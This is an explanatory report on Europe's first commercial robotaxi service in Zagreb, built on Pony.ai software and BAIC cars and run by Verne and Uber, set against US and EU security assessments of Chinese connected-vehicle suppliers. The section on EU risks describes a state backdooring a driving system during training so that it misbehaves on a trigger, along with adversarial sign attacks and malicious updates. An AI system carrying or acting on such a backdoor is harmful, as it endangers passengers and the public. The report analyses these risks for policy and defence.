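# Pony.ai, Uber and Verne in Zagreb: Chinese self-driving technology enters Europe

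## The companies, the car and the terms

Since 8 April 2026, people in Zagreb, the capital of EU member Croatia, have been able to book and pay for rides in robotaxis, which are taxis driven by software, with or without a human operator on board. The software comes from Pony.ai, a Chinese company, and the car comes from BAIC, a carmaker owned by Beijing's city government. Pony.ai called the service Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in its announcement, *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026).

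Verne, a Croatian start-up, owns the cars and runs the service. Uber, the American ride-hailing company, has offered the rides in its app since 19 August 2026. At first a trained person sat behind the wheel on every ride. On 10 September Pony.ai and Verne announced rides with nobody in the driver's seat, but only for invited passengers on a single 22-kilometre route (*Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb*, 2026).

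### The four companies

Pony.ai was founded in November 2016. It started work in Silicon Valley, California, set up subsidiaries in Beijing in 2017 and Guangzhou in 2018, and now has its head office in Guangzhou. James Peng, its founder, is chairman and chief executive, and Tiancheng Lou is the other executive director. The shares trade on Nasdaq in New York and, since 6 November 2025, in Hong Kong, where the listing raised about HK$6.45 billion after costs. At the end of March 2026 the company had more than 1,400 robotaxis in operation. These details come from Pony.ai's annual report, filed in Hong Kong as *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026).

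Pony.ai's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but it is a holding company with no substantive business of its own. Subsidiaries in China do a material part of the work, and Pony.ai tells investors that all its senior executives live in China for a significant portion of the time. Its American operation is small and mostly does research. People who call Pony.ai a Chinese company are referring to where its staff and management are, and its filings support that description.

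Pony.ai has no car factory, so it relies on carmakers. In April 2025 it launched three seventh-generation (Gen-7) robotaxi models, which it developed with Toyota and two Chinese manufacturers, GAC and BAIC. The cars in Zagreb are the BAIC model, the electric Arcfox Alpha T5.

BAIC Group (Beijing Automotive Group) has made vehicles since 1958. Beijing's municipal government owns it through the city's commission for state-owned assets. Monika (2026), in *BAIC Group reaches 40 million units of cumulative vehicle deliveries*, reported that the group passed 40 million deliveries in August, counting commercial vehicles and joint ventures. Arcfox is an electric car brand that the group created in 2017 and runs through a subsidiary listed in Shanghai. It delivered 80,581 cars in the first half of 2026, about 66% more than a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *BAIC BJEV reports June sales of 30,282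 units, up 152.54%* (2026).

Verne began in 2019 as P3 Mobility and later renamed itself after the novelist Jules Verne. Its founders, according to newmobility.news (2024), are Mate Rimac, whose Rimac Group builds electric hypercars, and two colleagues from that group, Marko Pejković and the designer Adriano Mudri. Pejković is chief executive. Verne originally planned to use a two-seat driverless hatchback with a driving system from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier. Rimac unveiled the car in June 2024, and it was to start work in Zagreb in 2026, the Italian news agency ANSA reported. Verne raised €100 million and in February 2025 began building a factory for the two-seater outside Zagreb.

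Verne launched in the city and year it had planned, but with a car and a driving system from other companies. Its own two-seater was still in prototype testing in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Uber, Pony.ai, and Rimac's Verne announce Europe's first commercial robotaxi service* (2026). Verne still aims to use the two-seater eventually. For now, the Croatian company owns, runs and maintains cars that others designed.

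Uber, which started in 2010 and connects riders with drivers in more than 70 countries, once tried to develop self-driving cars itself. It sold its self-driving unit to the American company Aurora in 2020. Since then it has signed up outside suppliers, including the Chinese firms Momenta and WeRide, and offered their cars through its app. It also intends to invest an undisclosed sum in Verne.

Pony.ai calls the resulting arrangement its joint deployment model. Pony.ai supplies the automated driving system (the sensors, computers and software that drive the car), while partners own and run the cars and find the passengers. The three companies describe how they divide these roles in Zagreb in *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026).

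| Task in Zagreb | Company |
|---|---|
| Builds the car, the Arcfox Alpha T5 | BAIC |
| Supplies the automated driving system | Pony.ai |
| Owns the fleet | Verne |
| Runs the service and seeks official approval | Verne |
| Sells the rides | Verne, in its own app since April; Uber, in its app since August |

The driverless rides so far have only national approval. Popa (2026) notes in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* that Croatia cleared them under its own rules, which is separate from type approval, the official certificate that a vehicle model meets EU rules.

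### How a Level 4 car drives

Engineers grade automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5. Most driver aids on sale today are below Level 4: the car may steer and brake, but the driver has to watch the road and step in when something goes wrong. At Level 4, the system does all the driving and needs no human to take over, but only within set places and conditions. Pejković has said that Verne adds a new zone of Zagreb only after detailed checks of how the system performs there.

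In *A Croatian startup, Uber, and Pony.ai are bringing a commercial robotaxi service*, Roy breaks such a car down into sensors that map the surroundings, software that plots a path, and actuators that work the steering, brakes and accelerator. Pony.ai gives a fuller account in its annual report, which it wrote for investors. The account is generous about how well everything works, but the order of the steps is standard in the industry.

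The car first has to sense its surroundings. Lidar sends out laser beams and measures their reflections to build a three-dimensional picture by day or night. Cameras detect what lidar measures poorly, such as the colour of a traffic light. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and works better than the other two in rain, snow and fog. The software combines data from all three, so the car can still detect objects on one side when low sun interferes with the camera there.

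The car also needs to determine its position to within a fraction of a lane. To do this, Pony.ai combines a precise satellite receiver, an inertial unit that measures acceleration and turning, and a high-definition map of the streets. Someone has to make that map beforehand, which is one reason a robotaxi cannot immediately start driving in a city that is new to it.

Next the software sorts the readings into objects (a van, a cyclist, a plastic bag in the wind) and tracks each one. It then computes several paths that each road user might take, with a probability for each path. Most of this relies on machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from large numbers of examples. Engineers add some common-sense limits by hand: a pedestrian does not usually move faster than ten metres a second, and a car does not usually cross a road barrier.

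In the next step, planning, the software chooses a route, a lane and a speed to suit the most likely forecasts, and keeps a response ready for the worst ones. Planning is hardest when the robotaxi's own move changes what others will do, such as when it reaches a junction at the same moment as a human driver. Pony.ai uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, for these cases. The last step, control, turns the plan into commands to the actuators. The whole cycle repeats many times a second.

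An incident in May 2026 illustrates how these steps work together. A reporter from the news agency AFP was riding through Zagreb when an oncoming vehicle veered into the wrong lane and the robotaxi stopped abruptly, according to The Star's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026). In a system of this kind, the sensors detect the vehicle, the forecast of its path changes until it crosses the robotaxi's own, and the planner switches to braking. A recorded voice apologised to the passengers, and the person behind the wheel did not have to intervene.

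Pony.ai has moved from strictly separate modules towards an end-to-end system, in which training shapes the whole chain from sensor readings to driving decisions, although it keeps some features of the modules. Much of the training takes place in PonyWorld, a simulator that generates artificial traffic, including scenes too rare or dangerous to stage on a road, such as a child suddenly appearing in front of the car. A trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning then adjusts the software towards driving that scores well for safety, comfort and efficiency. Pony.ai's engineers used to write many more of the rules by hand. Learned behaviour is not written out as a list of rules that outsiders can read, so an inspector has to test the car itself or rely on the tools Pony.ai has built to interpret its system.

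A Level 4 car has no driver to take over when a fault occurs, so it needs a way to fail safely. Pony.ai provides two fallback modes that run on physically separate sensors and computers. The car drives itself to a safe place after an ordinary fault, and after a critical one it at least stops in its lane without hitting anything.

All of this happens on board. During a ride that Verne filmed on 30 March, Pejković explained that the car can drive without an internet connection (Juurikas, 2026, *Verne robotaxi service launches for PUBLIC in Zagreb with 9 robotaxis*). The connection is used for other things, including remote help from staff and software updates.

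### Operators, remote assistance and updates

A safety operator is a trained person in the car who can take over the driving, and a "fully driverless" car has none on board. When Uber opened bookings in August, Popa (2026) stressed in *Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb* that the cars were "not yet driverless", because a licensed operator still sat at the wheel to monitor each ride. The operator on AFP's ride worked for Verne, not Pony.ai. Operators also take notes. During the ride that Verne filmed, the car slowed to 40 kilometres an hour where it should have slowed only to 70, and the operator reported the error. Pejković said that such things take a very long time to fix.

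Remote assistance means that staff outside the car watch it and advise or instruct it when it is stuck. According to the annual report, Pony.ai's remote assistants deal with unusual situations such as a temporary road closure or severe congestion. They can tell a car to pull over or take another route, but they cannot control it directly. One person at a bank of screens can look after several cars at once. Pejković likewise said that in Zagreb a car can request help when it cannot determine how to proceed, and a remote operator can confirm that it may pass an obstacle but cannot drive it. Alvarez (2026) reports in *First driverless robotaxi in Europe* that Verne's own remote team monitors the cars on the driverless rides.

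Other companies let people drive their cars remotely. Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026) describes the teledriving services of Elmo in Estonia and Vay, a company founded in Germany, where a remote driver steers an empty rental car to or from the customer. Tesla has confirmed that its staff can take over its robotaxis at low speed. Pony.ai presents the absence of such a function as a security advantage, since an intruder could control less. This argument has some merit, but an instruction to pull over or change route still affects where the car ends up, so "no direct control" is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. The descriptions of this limit also come from Pony.ai and Verne themselves.

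An over-the-air update is new software that a company sends to a car through its data connection. Cars that exchange data with outside servers are called connected vehicles. Robotaxi software needs frequent revision. Pony.ai lists regular updates among its safety routines, and the partners had to rework parts of the system for Europe, where, for example, the cars may not turn right at a red light as they can in China and the United States. An error like the one on the filmed ride also requires a change to the software or the map.

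A software update has a wider effect than remote assistance. A remote assistant deals with one car in one situation, and the software on board still carries out the manoeuvre. An update replaces some of that software in every car that receives it, and the change lasts until another update. The rule that remote staff cannot steer therefore does not limit what a new version of the software could make the cars do.

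## Up to 2025: how Pony.ai came to look to Europe

In January 2025, the US government barred Chinese driving systems from the American market, citing, among other reasons, what a software update can do to a car. The ban shut Pony.ai out of the country where it had started work. But the company had already had several difficult years in California, and it had signed its first European agreement ten months before the ban.

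### The crash and the permits in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with and without a safety driver. In 2021 Pony.ai became the eighth company to receive the driverless permit, joining Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and Cruise, backed by General Motors. It lost the permit six months later, according to Claims Journal's *California Halts Pony.ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021).

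The suspension followed a crash in Fremont, near San Francisco, on 28 October 2021. A Pony.ai car driving itself turned right and then hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. The crash injured nobody, but California suspended a driverless permit for the first time, as Insurance Journal's *California Halts Pony.Ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021) reported. The Robot Report considered the case unusual because no other vehicle was involved that could be blamed. Pony.ai found and repaired a software fault, and in March 2022 it agreed to a formal recall of three cars.

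The same month, NHTSA (2022), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether Pony.ai had reported the crash promptly and accurately. The company had filed four reports, the first one fifteen days after the crash.

In May 2022 the state also revoked Pony.ai's permit for testing with safety drivers. Officials cited "numerous" violations by the human drivers, according to TechNode's *California revokes Pony.ai permit in blow to company's self-driving aspirations* (2022). California wants safety drivers to have clean driving records, and it had concerns about three of the 71 Pony.ai employed for its 41 test cars. Pony.ai replied that it had driven 6.8 million test miles since 2017 without a reported injury.

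Pony.ai was testing in California again by June 2023, with safety drivers, but the American market no longer seemed to be a priority, according to Driving Vision News (2025). So the company's position in the United States was weak well before Washington acted, and none of the reasons California gave concerned China.

### The American connected-vehicle rule

The US Commerce Department asked for public comment on Chinese technology in cars on 1 March 2024. It proposed a ban that September and published the final version on 16 January 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). Donald Trump became president four days later and ordered a review of the rule, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Connected Vehicles Rule to Disrupt Supply Chain and Impose Compliance Obligations* (2025). The rule still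 took effect on 17 March 2025.

The department at first considered six systems, including batteries and ordinary driver aids, but settled on two after companies that replied to its questions asked for a narrower rule. The first is the vehicle connectivity system, the equipment and software a car uses to exchange radio signals above 450 megahertz, such as mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The second is the automated driving system, which the rule defines as a system that can do the entire driving task on a sustained basis, even if only in certain places. This includes Level 4 systems, even with a safety operator on board, because the definition depends on what the system can do.

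The rule bars both hardware and software from China or Russia for connectivity, but only software for automated driving. Chinese lidar therefore remains legal, although the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that it carries some risk.

| What the rule bars | When the ban starts |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling cars with Chinese or Russian software for connectivity or automated driving | Model year 2027 |
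| Sales of connected cars by manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control, even if the connectivity parts and driving software come from elsewhere | Model year 2027 |
| Commercial services that such manufacturers offer with self-driving cars | Model year 2027 |
| Importing Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

A model year is the year a manufacturer assigns to a version of a car, and it often begins before the calendar year does. The rule excludes vehicles that weigh more than 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms) when loaded. It also excludes most open-source software and the firmware that controls a single device. The department said it would propose a separate rule for heavy commercial vehicles.

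A further exemption covers software components that a supplier finished before 17 March 2026, as long as no company controlled by China or another listed adversary maintains or changes them afterwards. This helps Pony.ai little, because it updates its software regularly. It could help an American buyer more if that buyer took over existing code and maintained it without Chinese help.

#### The department's reasoning

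The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that Chinese law lets Beijing compel companies under its jurisdiction, including carmakers and their suppliers, to cooperate with its security services. Because a supplier of connectivity or driving software has privileged access to the car, the bureau reasons, Beijing could use the supplier to collect data from cars in the United States or manipulate those cars remotely. The bureau adds that China has already planted malicious software in American infrastructure networks, and treats this as a sign that the danger is urgent.

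Automated driving makes the concern more serious for two reasons. Tampering is hard to detect, because outsiders cannot read the software's learned behaviour from its code, and even a carmaker that buys such a system probably does not know all the data the supplier used to train it. The driving system is also connected to the car's internal network, and through it to the brakes, locks and airbags. The department gives the example of an update that makes a moving car open a door.

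One commenter on the draft called these threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese companies have good reason to avoid a conflict. The department conceded that many of the risks are "forward-looking", but replied that it wanted to act before anyone exploited them, and that in some circumstances China might find the strategic gain worth the conflict. It cited security researchers who loaded malicious software onto a car's connectivity unit and gained control of functions including acceleration. This shows that such an attack is technically possible, but not that a Chinese supplier has attempted one. The case for the rule depends mainly on legal power and access.

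#### How it applies to Pony.ai

The rule treats a company as Chinese if its head office or principal place of business is in China, wherever it is registered. Pony.ai therefore counts as Chinese because its head office is in Guangzhou, even though it is registered in the Cayman Islands. The nationality of individual engineers does not make a company's software Chinese.

An American carmaker therefore cannot sell a car of model year 2027 or later that runs Pony.ai's software. Pony.ai could not avoid the ban by fitting its system to American cars itself, because the rule counts fitting a driving system as manufacturing and bars manufacturers under Chinese control from offering a commercial robotaxi service. The joint deployment model would not help either, since someone would still have to sell or import cars with the barred software.

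The Bureau of Industry and Security can approve applications for individual transactions case by case, and it may attach conditions such as outside audits. Companies under Chinese control cannot use the broader permissions it offers others for low-risk cases. Research itself remains legal, since the rule covers imports, sales and commercial services.

Pony.ai's American business fits within what the restrictions still allow. The company has told investors that it runs no fleet of autonomous vehicles in the United States and might change, close or dispose of its research operation there if the restrictions tighten. In July 2025, after reports that Uber and its co-founder Travis Kalanick were interested in the American assets, Peng called the business "a very integral part" of Pony.ai but said "we might consider" a sale, according to Invezz's *Are Pony AI US operations really up for sale?*.

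### Luxembourg, the Gulf and three new partners

Pony.ai signed a memorandum of understanding with Luxembourg's government in March 2024 and opened a European research and testing hub there in September, according to Telematics Wire's *Pony.ai gets permit for testing L4 robotaxis in Luxembourg* (2025). Luxembourg Trade & Invest's *First autonomous cars to be tested on Luxembourg roads* reported that the company also planned to put its European data centre in the country. Peng has described Luxembourg's government as open-minded, and has said that the company needs a good relationship with the authorities before it enters a market because the industry is so heavily regulated.

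The local partner was Emile Weber, a transport company more than 150 years old that runs buses, taxis and rental cars. The two companies announced their agreement in October 2024. Emile Weber would supply local knowledge and operating data, and together they would work out how self-driving cars could fit into the country's transport.

Luxembourg's transport minister, Yuriko Backes, granted the test permit on 27 March 2025. According to Chronicle.lu's *Pony.ai granted authorisation to test autonomous vehicles in Luxembourg* (2025), it covered three vehicles for one year, only within the municipality of Lenningen, and required a trained supervisor on board at all times and a visible "scientific test" sign. The first cars were expected to be electric Hyundai Konas, according to Delano's *The first Pony-Emile Weber robotaxis hit Luxembourg roads* (2025). Testing then began.

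Pony.ai and Uber announced their agreement on 6 May 2025. According to *PONY AI Inc. and Uber Announce Strategic Partnership to Advance Autonomous Mobility* (2025), Pony.ai's cars would appear in the Uber app, first in "a key market in the Middle East later this year" and then in other countries. A safety operator would ride along during the pilot phase. The announcement did not name a city, give a number of cars or mention Europe as a place for the service. In an interview, Peng said that the two companies were exploring possible work in Europe, but that nothing was "set in stone".

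It is unclear whether any Uber customer in the Middle East rode in a Pony.ai car before the year ended. Haojun Wang, Pony.ai's chief financial officer, described the partnership in S&P Global's *Pony AI's vision for robo-taxis* as "enabling users in select markets to book a Pony ride", which could refer to either a running service or a plan.

Pony.ai was also working with governments in the Gulf. In May 2025 it signed a memorandum with Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority, which wants a quarter of all journeys in the emirate to be autonomous by 2030. They planned supervised trials in 2025 and fully driverless operation in 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *Pony.ai to start robotaxi trials with Dubai RTA this year* (2025). In keeping with that schedule, the authority announced test permits on 26 September for Pony.ai and two Chinese rivals, Baidu and WeRide (Dubai RTA's *Granting 3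 Companies Permits for Operational Autonomous Driving Tests on Dubai’s Roads* (2025)). Wang listed Qatar among the other countries where Pony.ai had obtained permits.

On 17 October Pony.ai added a European partner, the carmaker Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Opel. Under a non-binding memorandum, the two companies planned to fit Pony.ai's driving system to an electric van, the Peugeot e-Traveller. Stellantis would supply a van with the backup systems that Level 4 driving needs, and Pony.ai would supply the software that drives it. Vans of this size can carry up to eight people. Stellantis (2025) announced that test vans would appear in Luxembourg "in the coming months" and in other European cities from 2026.

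The last agreement of the year, on 25 November, was with Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company that competes with Uber. After testing, Bolt would offer Pony.ai's cars through its app in cities inside and outside the EU. Euronews' *Bolt partners with China's Pony.ai as robotaxi push accelerates in Europe* (2025) reported that Bolt had not said when the cars would be on the road, but Juurikas (2025), in *Europe*, put the first deployments in 2026 and expected a full service within a year after that.

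Neither agreement had produced a public service by the end of December 2025. In June 2026 Bolt, Stellantis and Pony.ai were still only announcing a joint test programme in Luxembourg, Bolt's first with autonomous vehicles (Reuters' *Bolt, Stellantis, Pony.ai to launch autonomous vehicle test program in Luxembourg*). Nobody in Europe paid for a ride in a Pony.ai robotaxi in 2025, and none of the partners the company had announced for Europe was Croatian.

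### The ban, the home market and the fares

When the Bolt agreement came out, Euronews linked it to American restrictions on Chinese self-driving companies, which were expanding in Europe. Momenta had also just agreed to test robotaxis with Uber in Germany, and Baidu had a deal with Lyft, Uber's American competitor, that would start in Germany and Britain. All three companies faced the same American ban and chose to expand in Europe, so the ban is a plausible cause.

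Peng has more or less confirmed part of this. Asked in September 2025 whether politics made the United States a harder market, he said that Pony.ai was keeping its research there and "minimizing our commercialization efforts", according to Semafor's *Mass deployment is just around the corner*. He named South Korea, Japan, the Middle East, Europe and possibly Australia as places to expand. He also said that American policy fluctuates and that the company might return when it changed.

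The ban was probably not Pony.ai's original reason for looking to Europe. The company signed its Luxembourg memorandum in the same month that the Commerce Department published its first questions, and the hub and the agreement with Emile Weber also came before the final rule. Managers may have expected trouble, since relations between the United States and China were already poor. But Pony.ai had also lost permits in California twice, which was reason enough to start looking elsewhere.

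Most of the larger agreements date from after January 2025, and the American ban may have made them more urgent. But Pony.ai would have had reason to look for foreign partners in 2025 even without the ban. It had raised about $260 million by listing its shares in New York in November 2024, and it now had the Gen-7 cars, which it could produce in larger numbers.

Competition at home is a weaker explanation. Wang told S&P Global that growth in mainland China was the company's primary focus and the foundation of its business. In November 2025 Pony.ai announced that its Gen-7 robotaxis in Guangzhou had broken even per vehicle (*PONY AI Inc. Realized Gen-7 Robotaxi City-Wide UE Breakeven*, 2025). It was also planning a much larger fleet. These are the company's own statements to investors, but they do not suggest that rivals were driving it out of China. Expanding abroad did not allow it to avoid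 those rivals either, as the permits in Dubai show.

Higher fares are a better reason to expand outside China. According to Fortune (2026), Peng looks for cities with relatively expensive taxis and favourable regulation. A robotaxi competes with human drivers, so it can charge more where they are expensive, while the cost of the driving system stays much the same. Pony.ai has acknowledged that discounts and promotions long kept its fare income in China minimal. Peng gave this account in September 2026, after the Zagreb service had opened, so it may make the company's decisions seem more orderly than they were. It does fit the choice of Luxembourg, where the company had found a willing government.

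However, fares alone cannot explain why Pony.ai chose Europe over the United States, because taxis are expensive in San Francisco too and Pony.ai already had engineers in California. Most likely, higher fares and cooperative governments made it worthwhile to go abroad, and the American rule removed the most obvious alternative. The rule probably explains Pony.ai's absence from American streets better than its arrival in Europe.

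European companies also had reasons to accept a Chinese supplier. Markus Villig, Bolt's founder and chief executive, said he would have liked a European self-driving partner but was "equally happy" to work with a Chinese or American one, Juurikas reported. He also warned that it would be a disaster if Europe ended up without its own self-driving technology. In December 2025 Bolt agreed with Stellantis to develop Level 4 vehicles for Europe, with trials by 2026 and production by 2029, according to S&P Global's *Stellantis and Bolt partner to develop Level 4 autonomous vehicles for Europe*. Stellantis makes the vehicles but relies on partners for the self-driving software, and Pony.ai was already one of them.

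## January and February 2026: the EU assesses the risks of connected cars

When Pony.ai signed up European partners in 2025, the EU had no equivalent of the American ban. On 13 February 2026, six weeks before the Zagreb agreement, EU governments published a joint assessment of how someone could misuse connected and automated vehicles. They concluded that existing law does too little about a carmaker or software supplier whose own government forces it to tamper with its products.

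The assessment comes from the NIS Cooperation Group, which brings together the member states, the European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The group gets its name and powers from the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, which lets it examine critical supply chains for digital technology. Two of its documents are dated 30 January: the *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), which deals with vehicles, and the *EU ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox* (2026), a general guide to judging suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT). Official copies of both are on the European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026) page.

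Neither document is binding. Both carry a disclaimer that they are advisory and cannot change the cybersecurity measures that apply in member states.

### How the experts ranked the risks

The assessment covers cars, vans, trucks and buses whose digital systems connect them to the outside world or enable automated driving. It deals almost entirely with malicious acts, not accidents or faults.

The work had three phases. Member states first asked national experts from various sectors to identify the most relevant risks. The same experts then categorised each risk by impact and likelihood, and gave their reasons. Finally, the group's delegates discussed the results at a workshop and in follow-up talks, and agreed on conclusions and recommendations.

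The experts identified 107 risks. They rated 14 of them "critical" for impact and "medium" for likelihood, the highest combination any risk received. The group considered this the level at which governments might need to act together and could no longer dismiss a risk as improbable. The codes in the table are the group's own.

| Area | Top risks |
|---|---|
| Processing and decision-making | Deceptive inputs change how the driving system behaves (RS_50); a hostile state alters the system during training (RS_51); an attacker reaches it through another system in the car (RS_49) |
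| Vehicle controls | An attacker disrupts the car's radio interfaces while it is moving (RS_04), makes the battery overheat and burn (RS_05) or manipulates the electronic control units (RS_06) |
| Communication and connectivity | An attacker uses the connection to enter other systems (RS_56) |
| Sensors | An attacker enters other systems through the sensors (RS_35), or the sensors through other systems (RS_36) |
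| Charging | An attacker overcharges the battery until it overheats or explodes (RS_103) |
| Cloud and backend servers | An attacker hides a backdoor in widely used open-source code (RS_98) or tampers with an over-the-air update (RS_82) |
| High-risk suppliers | A hostile state presses a carmaker (RS_17) or a major parts supplier (RS_20) to alter vehicles |

These ratings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies. The group did not publish the individual scores, and its method paper is an internal document, so outsiders cannot check how much the experts disagreed.

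Experiments show that many of the attacks are possible. In 2015 two researchers remotely manipulated the transmission, steering and brakes of an unmodified car, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2023 another team used a Bluetooth connection to get into the internal network of a Tesla Model 3. A year later, a researcher showed that he could unlock a Kia and start its engine knowing only its licence plate number.

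Researchers have also deceived the software that interprets a car's surroundings. In 2018 a team misled image-recognition software with black-and-white stickers on road signs. Another team hid a phantom road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a car on autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. In 2025 researchers sent false signals from 110 metres away to the lidar of a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour.

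Outside such experiments, the group knows of no recorded attack directly on a car's onboard AI. It says such an attack would be hard to prove or trace because the systems are so complex. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. It also means the experts based their "medium" rating for these risks on what seemed plausible rather than on actual incidents.

### When the supplier is the risk

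In 11 of the 14 top risks, the attacker could be anyone with enough skill, including a criminal gang. The other three involve what the group calls a "hostile third country", meaning a state outside the EU. The group does not name any such country or mention Pony.ai or BAIC.

In RS_17, such a state presses a carmaker in its jurisdiction to put hidden, malicious hardware, software or updates into its vehicles, so that someone can physically manipulate the whole fleet. In RS_20, the state does this through a major parts supplier, such as a cloud provider or a maker of sensors or control units. In Zagreb, BAIC is the carmaker and Pony.ai is closer to a parts supplier, although Pony.ai's system does all the driving.

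RS_51 concerns training. A state alters the driving system while it is still learning, so that the system behaves unexpectedly in specific situations abroad. It might misread the road, or act as a weapon at a set moment or on a command. Ordinary test drives would probably not reveal this, because the testers would not know which situation triggers the behaviour. The group considers this risk very hard to assess, and notes that manufacturers normally have strong legal and commercial reasons to make their systems work properly. (Its conclusions print the code RS_50 for this risk by mistake.)

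Any attacker could be behind RS_82, the tampered update, but the group argues that it greatly amplifies the supplier risks. Suppliers send updates routinely, so a malicious update would not stand out. A government that thoroughly inspected a robotaxi before its first ride would also learn little about the software the car might be running a month later.

The group points out that manufacturers can already access their vehicles remotely. In 2022 a tractor manufacturer remotely disabled machines that Russian forces had stolen in Ukraine. Ford, Nissan, Volvo and Stellantis offer anti-theft services that can immobilise a car or switch off some of its features. Chinese companies are not unusual in having such access. The group is concerned that some governments could force a company to use it, and that the fear of lawsuits and a ruined reputation, which restrains most manufacturers, would then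 not be enough to stop the company.

It is unclear how likely this is. The group gives no example of a state that has sabotaged vehicles through a supplier. It calls abuse by manufacturers unlikely and a weaponised fleet a "black swan" event, which is hard to reconcile with a rating of "medium". Its case depends more on severity, since an attack on many cars at once could kill people. That can justify precautions against an improbable event, but how far they should go also depends on what they cost.

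The experts also considered the risk that suppliers hand over data to their governments. None of the risks of this kind (RS_18, RS_21 and RS_23) reached the top 14, because the experts lowered their impact scores on the grounds that such data collection is already happening. This reasoning is strange, since how often something happens would normally affect its likelihood, not its impact. The group still insists that the danger is real. Someone with the data could track individuals, even from anonymised records, or combine images and locations to map who visits a military site.

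### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 leave out

The EU applies two United Nations rules on car cybersecurity through type approval. UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system. This is a set of procedures for finding and countering threats to the vehicle, its supply chain and the servers that support it, and for monitoring new threats throughout the vehicle's life.

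UN Regulation 156 requires a similar management system for software updates. The authorities certify this system and reassess it at least every three years. The manufacturer must keep records of its updates and sign them digitally so that a car can verify where they come from. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to an earlier version or a safe state.

*Connected Vehicle Cybersecurity* (Weber and Pericàs Riera, 2025) reports that Porsche stopped selling its combustion-engined 718 models in the EU because adapting their connected components to the technical rules on cybersecurity would have cost too much.

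The NIS Cooperation Group accepts that these rules address many of the top risks, as long as manufacturers apply them properly. But both regulations rely on the manufacturer to look for threats, sign updates and check their contents. A digital signature blocks software from anyone else, but if a government orders the manufacturer to send a harmful update, that update will carry a valid signature and the car will install it.

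The group attributes this gap to the fact that legislators created type approval mainly for traffic safety. The authorities and companies that apply it lack the resources to deal with organised, possibly state-backed attacks. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's newer security law for digital products, does not close the gap. It exempts vehicles because Regulation 155 already covers them, and applies only to certain components sold separately.

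This reasoning is sound, but it applies to every manufacturer, including Volkswagen and Tesla, which also check their own updates. An independent body could test updates from all companies. The group instead recommends measures against the suppliers that a foreign government is most likely to coerce, which would be easier to carry out but would leave everyone else's updates without independent checks.

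### The Norwegian bus tests

The group cites a test by Ruter, which runs half of Norway's public transport, as evidence that manufacturers can build in access that customers do not know about. In 2025 Ruter took two electric buses into a disused mine west of Oslo, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

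The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, but Yutong could reach each of its buses through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card to update software and run diagnostics. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that this connection gave Yutong access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Yutong could therefore, in theory, stop a bus or make it unusable. It could not drive the bus remotely, and the cameras had no internet connection.

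Yutong denied that anyone could control or deactivate its buses from China. It told the newspaper *Berliner Zeitung* that the bus's communication unit has no physical link to the steering, propulsion or brakes, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). The two accounts agree that nobody can steer the bus from outside, but they differ over the power supply. This difference matters because a bus that loses power will stop even if nobody touches the brakes.

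Ruter described ordinary maintenance access that a manufacturer could misuse. It did not report that Yutong had ever disabled a bus. Others have described the result more strongly. The EU group writes of an "undisclosed functionality" for stopping the vehicle, and RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, reports that Ruter found the buses to be a national security risk.

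The comparison also does not show that Chinese buses are more dangerous than European ones. Ruter tested one bus from each company, and the older one was safer from this kind of interference because it could not receive updates. In Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), the Danish transport company Movia said that the Norwegian advisers who presented the findings saw this as a problem with all vehicles that contain such electronics, "not a Chinese bus concern".

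Removing the SIM card would prevent remote deactivation but also disable other connected services, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. Ruter decided to keep the connection and control it. It is building firewalls and delaying incoming signals so that its staff can look at an update before it reaches a bus. This is feasible because the bus's systems are only loosely integrated and a single route leads to its critical functions. Ruter is also tightening its requirements for future purchases.

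Ruter expects this to become harder. It compares the buses to a car from 2016 and warns that the risk will grow as vehicles gain driver aids and automation. A Level 4 robotaxi is already far more automated than the buses. Yutong could point out that its communication unit is not connected to the brakes, but Pony.ai could not say the same, because its software has to operate the brakes to drive.

Almost a year later, the Nordic countries were still working on the problem. In August 2026, Norway's transport ministry proposed guidance for public buyers and an exemption from the zero-emission requirement for buses where security or emergency planning made it necessary, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). In September, Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reported in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that Movia was also planning to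 tighten its security. The same month, Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argued in *ITS Norway mener* that adding or removing one SIM card would not solve the security problem.

### The recommendations and the test for a high-risk supplier

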